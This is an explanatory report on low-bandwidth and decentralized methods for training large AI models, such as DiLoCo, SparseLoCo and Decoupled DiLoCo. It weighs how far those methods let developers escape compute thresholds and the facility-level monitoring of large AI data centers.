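# Decentralized low-bandwidth training and the monitoring of large AI data centers

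## What does monitoring of large AI facilities look for?

Low-communication training methods let separated groups of computer chips train one AI model while exchanging little data. They have become a concern for AI governance because many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on facility-level monitoring, which assumes that training a very capable model requires a very large building full of specialized chips, and that officials can find, register and inspect that building. Whether a developer can escape this monitoring by spreading a training run over many sites depends on what monitors can see and what counts under the rules.

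### Training compute and the case for one big building

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. To set them, training repeats the same steps many times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch.

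Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a training run. The standard estimate is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight per token to run the model forward and four to compute the gradient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as a benchmark. That model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has 405 billion weights, so the formula gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

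AI chips are processors that do many of these arithmetic operations at once, and FLOP/s is the number they do per second. Nvidia's H100 is the common reference chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format, regardless of which chips perform them. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 about 3,200 years. A hundred thousand H100s, each achieving 40 percent of its rated speed, would finish in about a month.

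So developers have to divide the work, usually through data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this as training several copies of the model at once, each on its own share of the data, and then synchronizing them. In the traditional form, the copies pool their gradients after every batch, so they all make the same update and stay identical.

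That pooling ties a run to one place because it needs high bandwidth (the amount of data a connection carries per second). At two bytes per weight, one full gradient for a model of 405 billion weights is 810 gigabytes. Rahman gives 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more as standard for connections inside a modern data center. A single 400 Gbit/s link would move the gradient in about 16 seconds. A household connection of 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours, and a run needs many thousands of updates.

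Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, also matters because chips sit idle while they wait for each other's results. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of such a model alone fill more than ten of them. Engineers therefore split each copy of the model across several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within every update.

Rahman adds that putting the chips together lets technicians maintain them all in one location, and that chips that share memory tolerate hardware failures better, so the developer needs to save the state of the run less often.

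The demand for electricity, however, is a reason to spread training out. Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts (MW), and they cited projections of 5 gigawatts (GW) or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much power to one customer, and some companies had already begun to train across several sites.

### How outsiders find a large site

Rahman thinks a frontier-scale data center cannot be hidden because it uses so much electricity and is so large that power-grid monitoring and satellite imagery will both detect it. The best public test of that view is the work of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of large AI data centers but cannot compel disclosure.

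Epoch AI finds candidate facilities through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media, then studies each one using satellite images, permit documents, company disclosures and sometimes drone or thermal imagery (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). Construction makes facilities easier to detect because a building site is visible for months before the first chip runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest facilities go from empty land to operation in under two years.

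Analysts next estimate IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site needs enough cooling equipment to remove it, much of it on roofs or in the open. If analysts know nothing else, they can infer IT power from the cooling equipment they can see. If they know the type and number of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable but less often possible. To estimate the power of the whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, they multiply IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

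Epoch AI reckons that its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. That is loose for accounting and quite good enough to establish that a giant data center exists. Its latest figures for five of the largest sites are these:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
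| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 hours at its full rated speed. These figures change quickly. Epoch AI's list of November 6, 2026 still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten months.

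Power is only a rough guide to computing speed. New Carlisle draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. Power also doesn't show what the chips are doing. A data center can train one model, train twenty, or answer the queries of millions of users, and Epoch AI warns that a whole site may not be working on a single training run. Imagery and power records can therefore set an upper limit on what a site could train, but someone has to ask the operator or go inside to learn what it did train.

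Monitors can also compare the number of AI chips sold with the number in known buildings. If far more have been sold, the rest must be somewhere else. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Epoch AI had used financial reports and analysts' estimates to put the computing capacity of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes how it used power disclosures and financial filings to estimate the capacity used by each of five leading developers.

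In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of 86 sites covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The gap is partly deliberate, because Epoch concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and, in the United States, on those that will reach roughly 100 MW. It also says that smaller sites are harder to find and can together account for a lot of power. At the ratios in the table, 100 MW supports roughly 80,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents, so a site below that size can still have substantial computing power.

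A government with access to grid records, customs data and spy satellites could presumably locate large data centers better than Epoch AI can with public evidence. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* suggests that states could do so within days or weeks. It is part of an earlier draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Nobody has tested that estimate, but Epoch AI's record makes it believable for the largest sites.

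### What the rules count

Rules on large-scale AI use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold applies to a model and is based on the total number of operations used to train it, wherever they took place. A reporting threshold applies to hardware and is based on the number of operations per second that a group of chips could perform, whatever the chips are doing. Satellites and power meters provide direct evidence only about hardware.

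The European Union's AI Act applies its compute threshold to individual models. Under the version in force since July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so counts as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. According to a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cumulative compute includes the initial training, the generation of synthetic data, and fine-tuning (later and usually smaller rounds of training).

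California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The legislature acknowledged in a finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

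The worry is about what a model can do, but monitoring counts operations as a proxy because developers can estimate compute before training. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say they would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those in advance.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both kinds of threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing capacity. Until the Commerce Department set different criteria, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

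Sources give the networking figure as either 100 or 300 Gbit/s because they draw on different documents. The order uses 100, while the regulation that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to implement the order uses 300 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal also dropped the wording about machines being together in a single data center, which matters more here than the change in the number. Two halves of a cluster in different cities were two clusters under the order, but could have counted as one under the proposal if the link between them was fast enough.

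Neither definition is in force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the regulation as unfinished in November 2024, and a new order revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.

A cluster at the order's reporting threshold, equal to about 101,000 H100s, could perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in 12 days at its theoretical maximum or in a month at a more realistic pace. A government that knew of every cluster at or above the threshold would therefore know of every building that could train a reportable model that quickly on its own. The Commerce Department expected the two thresholds together to apply to between zero and 15 companies.

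MIRI's proposed agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is far stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips at 2025 prices) and could run it only in a monitored facility.

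The agreement also had to say when separate chips make up one cluster. In the original wording, which MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes, chips belong to the same networked cluster if any one of three things is true:

- they are in the same physical place;
- the total bandwidth between their separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- they "are networked to perform workloads together".

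Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would never break it by accident, but low enough to make training across several unregistered groups of chips difficult. Hardly any individual owns 16 H100s or has an internet connection of 25 Gbit/s. MIRI has since added a limit on memory. Scher and colleagues expect a cap on unmonitored computing speed to make a prohibited run "infeasibly slow". Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at their full rated speed, and about five years at 40 percent of it.

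The arithmetic holds only for a single cluster. Forty unregistered clusters that could work together without loss would need less than three weeks at full speed. The third condition in the definition already forbids this, because it counts chips that train a model together as one cluster, however slow the link between them. But inspectors would still have to find the clusters, and sixteen H100-equivalents draw perhaps 15 to 20 kilowatts, several thousand times less than the sites Epoch AI sets out to find.

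### Three ways to spread out a run

Policy writing often uses the word "distributed" for different arrangements. Kryś and colleagues distinguish arrangements in which one organization coordinates many sites from those in which many contributors work without a central coordinator.

In multi-data-center training, which Kryś and colleagues call distributed training, one company coordinates the training of one model across several large sites that it owns or rents, mainly because no single site can get enough electricity. They name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Every site is large enough to show up in satellite images, and the company is not necessarily hiding anything, but an outside observer can miss that the sites are training the same model.

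In decentralized training, many independent contributors pool their chips over the internet. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights from the startup Prime Intellect, used chips on different continents. Such training may involve no large facility, and it can be unclear whom a regulator should hold responsible. As of mid-2025, however, no training system had become fully decentralized, according to Kryś and colleagues. An open run is also hard to keep secret, because its organizers have to recruit contributors.

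In sub-threshold training, a single developer divides a run among small sites that each fall below the reporting threshold, so that none has to register. Kryś and colleagues discuss a similar tactic called compute structuring, in which a customer splits a job among several cloud providers so that no part triggers a rule. Rahman models the harder version of sub-threshold training, in which a well-funded developer has to stay within MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site while a government searches for it.

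The EU and California thresholds apply to all three arrangements in principle, because they are based on total operations, regardless of location. But it is difficult to find out that a run has taken place, especially for sub-threshold training, where the developer has a strong incentive to deny it. Rahman points out that even after inspectors find one such site, they may be unable to prove that it is part of a larger run.

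## How can a large model be trained over slow connections?

A typical household internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary data parallelism would take at that speed for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. At each update a node has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one, at 32 bits per weight:

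2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbit/s ≈ 8 days

At 8 days each, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, not counting the time for arithmetic. On the same assumptions, nodes could synchronize a model of at most 600 million weights within ten minutes.

Nodes can spend less time waiting for data if they exchange updates less often, send fewer bits each time, or keep computing while the data travels. Low-communication training methods combine these techniques in different ways.

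### Training alone and combining later

The idea of exchanging less often predates large language models. Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, analyzed a scheme in which each worker trains its own copy of a model by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic batch-by-batch method, and the workers average their copies only occasionally. For convex problems, where the error has a single valley, Stich proved that local SGD converges at the same rate per gradient calculated as ordinary parallel training. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to √T, where T is the total number of steps. For a run of 235,000 steps, √T is about 485.

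Neural networks aren't convex, so the proof guarantees nothing about them, and most earlier experiments synchronized at least every 20 steps. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, stretched the interval to 500. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, came from Google DeepMind and builds on federated averaging, a relative of local SGD for devices that each keep their own data. One round goes like this:

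1. Every replica copies the shared weights, θ(t−1).
2. Replica i takes H inner steps on its own share of the data and arrives at new weights, θᵢ(t). It uses AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the step size to each weight.
3. The replica calculates its pseudo-gradient, Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. The k replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer updates the shared weights, θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ), and the next round begins.

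Step 3 subtracts the new weights from the old ones so that an optimizer can use the result, the pseudo-gradient Δᵢ, as a gradient. Optimizers subtract gradients from the weights, and subtracting Δᵢ from the old weights gives the replica's new ones.

For the outer optimizer, DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' movement into the current one:

m ← βm + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

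Here α is the outer learning rate and β sets how much of the earlier updates carries over. If the outer optimizer just subtracts Δ, the result is the average of the replicas, as in federated averaging. If H is also 1 and the inner optimizer is SGD, DiLoCo is equivalent to ordinary data parallelism. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly.

A pseudo-gradient contains one number per weight, so it is as large as a gradient. All of the reduction in traffic comes from sending it once every H steps, so H = 500 cuts traffic 500-fold. The team chose 500 after trying intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps on a model of 150 million weights. More frequent exchange gave better models, but reducing H below 500 brought little further gain. At H = 1,000, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) was only 2.9 percent higher than at H = 50.

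In the main experiment, eight replicas trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps each, starting from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. They reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same data, compute and duration. A single copy that used the same compute to make eight times as many updates did better, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

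For the DeepSeek example, H = 500 leaves 470 exchanges of 8 days each, which take about ten years in total. Infrequent exchange is therefore not enough by itself for a model of that size on a household line. Each exchange is also still one very large burst of data, during which the chips sit idle.

### Sending parts of the model while computing

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, addressed the burst of traffic and the idle time. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronized the fragments at different steps. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every weight still crosses the link once per 100 steps, so total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is lower. For a 24-layer model divided into three-layer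 fragments, the peak fell to an eighth.

A replica also keeps training after it has sent a fragment. By the time the combined version comes back, τ steps later, the replica's own version has changed, so it mixes the two:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × combined version

Here α is a mixing factor, not the learning rate above. Setting it to 0 discards the changes the replica made to that fragment in the meantime, while 0.5 gives equal weight to the replica's version and the synchronized one. On a model of 500 million weights, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by less than 0.2 percent. But Douillard and colleagues recommend delays of no more than five steps, because longer ones saved little more time.

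The third change is quantization, or rounding numbers so they take up fewer bits. Each number in a pseudo-gradient shrinks to 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its order of magnitude. The receiving replicas add the numbers at 32 bits to keep the sum accurate.

The team tested the full method by training a model with one billion weights on 250 billion tokens. Ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. This 400-fold reduction is expected from synchronizing a hundredth as often and using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45. The team estimated that training over a 1 Gbit/s link would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with data parallelism, compared with 6.75 hours if communication took no time.

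In its developers' simulations, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95 percent of the time with links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion weights. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for the same three sizes. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grows with model size because a larger model also takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the data to travel. The main training experiments used only two replicas, though, so they are weak evidence about runs with dozens.

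Overlap can also hide very little communication on a slow link, because five steps of computing hide only what can be sent during those steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports negligible gains from overlap at the low bandwidths it studied. It also describes an attempt to train a model of 1.5 billion weights with a five-step overlap but without dividing the model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Dividing the model into fragments therefore seems to keep training stable when updates arrive late.

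### Sending only the numbers that matter

Quantization can't go below one bit per number. To save more bandwidth, replicas have to leave out most of the numbers, which is called sparsification. They can pick the numbers to send at random or send only the k largest ("top-k"). In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, rounding to 4 bits did no harm, but dropping values made the model significantly worse, especially when they were dropped at random.

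Error feedback is the usual remedy. Each replica stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined error feedback with DiLoCo's infrequent exchange, top-k sparsification and 2-bit quantization. They call the result SparseLoCo. After its inner steps, each replica does the following:

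- It adds the new pseudo-gradient to its store: e ← βe + Δ.
- It picks out the largest entries and rounds them: Δ̂ = Q(Top-k(e)).
- It sends Δ̂ and removes it from the store: e ← e − Δ̂.

All replicas then average the messages and subtract the result, times a learning rate, from the shared weights.

Suppose a weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.3 in every round, β is 0.95, and only values above 1 are large enough to send. The stored value grows from 0.30 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the replica sends it in the fourth round. The replica therefore sends small but steady changes after a delay, while changes that reverse direction each round largely cancel out.

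The store is a fading sum of past pseudo-gradients, as is the momentum in DiLoCo's outer optimizer, so Sarfi and colleagues tested whether one could replace the other. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each replica kept its own momentum and deleted the largest entries from it after every exchange, much as error feedback does, the loss was 2.761. SparseLoCo therefore drops outer momentum. Adding top-k while keeping outer momentum had given poor results, which helps explain why sparsification had looked unpromising.

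The next table gives the results for a model of 512 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. DeMo is an earlier method that compresses the updates but exchanges them at every step. Each total is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of numbers sent | Bits per number | Message size | Exchanges | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
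| Ordinary data parallelism | 100% | 16 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 8 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 8 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 2 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 2 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

When SparseLoCo kept about 3 percent of the numbers, it nearly matched ordinary training with roughly a nine-hundredth of the traffic. When it kept under 1 percent, it did slightly worse than DiLoCo. Dropping too many numbers therefore lowers quality, but results from a model this small don't establish where that limit lies for a large one.

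### An example with 72 billion weights

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model of 72 billion weights over the internet with independent participants. They report a compression ratio of more than 146, which is hard to interpret without knowing what they compressed from.

The compression ratio of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers. The software is set to divide the weights into blocks of 4,096 and send the 64 largest entries of each block. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can distinguish 4,096 positions. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, or about 0.219 bits per weight, and 32 divided by 0.219 is 146. Many training systems send 16-bit numbers, and relative to those the ratio is 73.

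The run assumed an upload speed of at most 110 Mbit/s. At that speed, one replica's upload per outer step would take:

| Format | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per weight | 288 GB | 5.8 hours |
| 16 bits per weight | 144 GB | 2.9 hours |
| SparseLoCo | 1.97 GB | 143 seconds |

The replicas computed for 20 minutes per outer step and spent about 11 percent of their time uploading compressed pseudo-gradients. Uploading uncompressed 32-bit pseudo-gradients would have taken about 95 percent of their time.

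Each replica picks its own largest entries, so in this system every participant downloaded the others' messages separately. With 20 replicas, each participant downloads 19 messages totaling about 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at the assumed download limit of 500 Mbit/s. The total grows with every replica that joins.

Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round, well under either estimate. The upload alone would need about 225 Mbit/s to finish in that time. Presumably the participants' links were faster than the stated limits, or the messages were smaller than the published settings imply. The calculated times are safer for judging what a connection of a given speed can do.

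### Replicas that don't wait for each other

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, all replicas must reach the same step before they exchange anything, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2026) removes this requirement. The system consists of several replicas, called learners, and a central program, called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights.

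The model has 24 fragments, and at every step the learners send one of them to the syncer and carry on training. The syncer needs replies from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which is usually one. If there is time before the learners need the result, it waits a little longer so that others can contribute. It then averages the fragments it has received, giving more weight to learners that processed more tokens, and sends the new fragment back. A learner that missed the exchange can take part in the next one. If a learner has been down for a long time, it copies the current state from another learner before rejoining.

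The extra wait matters a great deal when the hardware is mixed. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model of 2 billion weights on two generations of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest learners 18 percent slower than the fastest, and then added further variation in speed. The three arrangements compared as follows, with scores averaged over text and image benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Useful computing time | Text score | Image score |
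|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, then use the spare time | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

To test uptime, the team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, which means a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight learners, some part of the system was always training, and the full run did 88 percent of the useful work it could have done without failures. Ordinary data parallelism achieved 58 percent if it could shrink and continue after a failure, and 27 percent if it couldn't. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent, which makes the new method's advantage look larger than a comparison with the 58 percent would.

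The bandwidth figures also come from a simulation of training a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centers. To keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time with one-second steps, data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit numbers and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers. In a training experiment, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because its error feedback adds the rounding errors back in later rounds, although the two teams also rounded differently.

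Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion weights, its model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for data parallelism. On images it scored 55.3 against 56.2, and it was also slightly behind at 2 and 5 billion weights. A separate model of 5 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens, with simulated failures like those expected in a system of 1.2 million chips. It scored 69.8 on text, against 69.7 for data parallelism under the same failures.

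The Decoupled DiLoCo team also trained a model of 12 billion weights in a real run, with eight learners in different parts of the United States. Douillard puts the connections at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a speed that existing links between data centers can provide. The run went about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center, while data parallelism over the same distances was more than ten to twenty times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. Still, the run is direct evidence that distant data centers can train one model together without a purpose-built network. Most homes, however, have far slower connections.

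Learners can also join for part of a run. Another experiment began with four learners and at times used as many as 16, to imitate chips that become free at night. The run finished in 62 percent of the original time with the same total compute. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80 percent, because it lost time adding them and synchronizing over long distances.

### Splitting the model itself

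All the methods so far require each replica to hold the complete model. AdamW stores two running averages alongside each weight, so training at 32-bit precision takes at least 12 bytes per weight. For 72 billion weights that is 864 GB, which takes eleven H100s to hold. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds up to 8 bytes per weight, though these extra bytes can be stored in a computer's ordinary memory. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Owners of gaming computers can join such a run only if the organizers split the model across computers.

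Pipeline parallelism splits the model by giving each node a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first node processes some text and passes its activations, a list of intermediate results for each token, to a node that holds the second stage. The last stage computes the error, and gradients then travel back along the same route. Nodes have to exchange this data during every update, so they can't wait 500 steps between exchanges as in DiLoCo.

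Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, adapted the technique to unreliable machines. Their system forms temporary pipelines at random from available nodes and moves nodes between stages when some fail. They trained a model with one billion weights, or about 13 billion if shared weights are counted separately for each layer. They used cheap cloud chips that the provider could take back at any moment, on connections slower than 200 Mbit/s.

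Larger models need less bandwidth per unit of computing. If a model becomes twice as wide, meaning that it uses twice as many numbers to represent each token, the activations double but the arithmetic roughly quadruples, so the ratio of bandwidth to computing roughly halves.

Activations are still very large, and they are harder to compress than pseudo-gradients because errors build up from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company Pluralis Research, which also calls these networks Protocol Models, addresses this by designing the model so that its activations always lie in a small subspace, a restricted set of directions. If a list of 5,000 numbers can vary in only 50 directions, 50 numbers are enough to describe it. The method cut traffic by up to 99 percent, and training over 80 Mbit/s links converged as well as training in a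 data center with 100 Gbit/s links.

Pluralis has since used the method in a public run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training system, which is unrelated to the AGORA database of AI laws, and a model of 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, training on 500 billion tokens would send about 10 petabytes in each direction across every boundary between stages. Compression reduces this to around 100 terabytes, spread over the many nodes that hold copies of each stage.

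Those copies also have to stay alike. Every 20 steps, the nodes holding the same stage average 5 percent of its weights in the background, so they cover all the weights every 400 steps. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor would need 113 Mbit/s for averaging with 16-bit numbers and 186 Mbit/s with 32-bit numbers. In simulated tests at 200 Mbit/s, under 15 percent of averaging rounds did not fully complete. Incomplete rounds were more common at 50 and 100 Mbit/s.

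The system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. One likely reason is that nodes saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass, which raised the arithmetic from about six operations per weight per token to eight. Once contributors met the minimum bandwidth, the speed of the run depended on network delay and the type of chip. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, and only its own nodes did the averaging, so the run wouldn't have worked with home computers alone. None of the nodes ever held the whole model, which is unusual and could matter for establishing who possesses it.

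### Why reinforcement learning needs less bandwidth

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is the hardest stage to do over slow connections. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, often to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to Epoch AI, writing the attempts takes more chip time than calculating the gradients, because the speed of the chips' memory limits how fast the model can write.

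A node that only generates attempts doesn't need to send gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token, is 40 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbit/s connection uploads in about 5 milliseconds. A 16-bit gradient for a model with 32 billion weights is 64 GB and would take well over two hours to upload over the same connection. The nodes also don't need to communicate with each other, and if one drops out, the training run loses only that node's unfinished attempts.

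The large transfer goes the other way, because the nodes need the new weights after the model changes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep writing attempts with an old version, often two to five updates behind, while the next one downloads. Epoch AI describes how Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, this way. Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts from which the model had nothing to learn, which further increased the share of the work that went into writing attempts. The nodes that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that did the training.

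The nodes that calculate gradients still need fast links or one of the low-communication methods above. The nodes that write attempts only need enough memory to run the model, which is about 64 GB for 32 billion weights at 16 bits. Training the same model with AdamW at 32 bits takes at least 384 GB. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable model. Prime Intellect used QwQ-32B, which had already been pretrained.

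## How much is lost when training is spread out?

A spread-out run usually needs more compute than a single-site run to produce an equally good model. Its quality-adjusted compute is the amount of well-allocated, single-site compute that would match its model's quality. If a spread-out run uses 10^24 FLOP but only matches what one data center could do with 5 × 10^23, its quality-adjusted compute is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a loss of half.

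Researchers usually report differences in loss, which look deceptively small. The main study of how DiLoCo behaves at different scales is by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. For ordinary data-parallel training of a model with N weights, they fitted this law:

L ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

They gave each model 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the most efficient ratio. Training compute, 6ND, is then 120N², so loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.0477. To make up for a 1 percent increase in loss, a developer needs about 1.23 times the compute (1.01^(1/0.0477)), and for a 5 percent increase, about 2.8 times. The conversions below use this rule and are rough, especially for teams that trained on other data.

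### Drift and compression

Between outer steps, the replicas train on different data, so their weights drift apart. The longer they train alone, the less their average resembles the model that constant synchronization would have produced. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with eight replicas of a model with 178 million weights. Going from 30 to 60 inner steps raised DiLoCo's loss by 0.2 percent, but going from 30 to 240 raised it by 2 percent, a difference equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in compute.

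Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better. That trend is hard to see in the smaller models in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025). Going from 30 to 100 inner steps raised their loss by 0.7 to 0.9 percent at several sizes between 35 and 500 million weights.

Compression does little harm until it becomes extreme. In the SparseLoCo experiments, sending about 3 percent of the numbers was equivalent to raising the compute needed by 8 percent, and sending under 1 percent was equivalent to more than doubling it. Horoi and colleagues tried two ways of dropping values without error feedback, and the more they dropped, the worse the model became.

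Epoch AI made a rough comparison using a complete training run. INTELLECT-1, which combined 100 inner steps with 8-bit numbers, scores about as well on Epoch's capability index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time trained with similar compute. But the two models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

### Why averaging many replicas wastes work

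Averaging the replicas' updates reduces noise but doesn't add their progress together. If eight replicas each take 30 inner steps, they do 240 steps' worth of arithmetic, but their average moves only about as far as one replica does in 30 steps. Ordinary data parallelism has the same problem when batches become very large.

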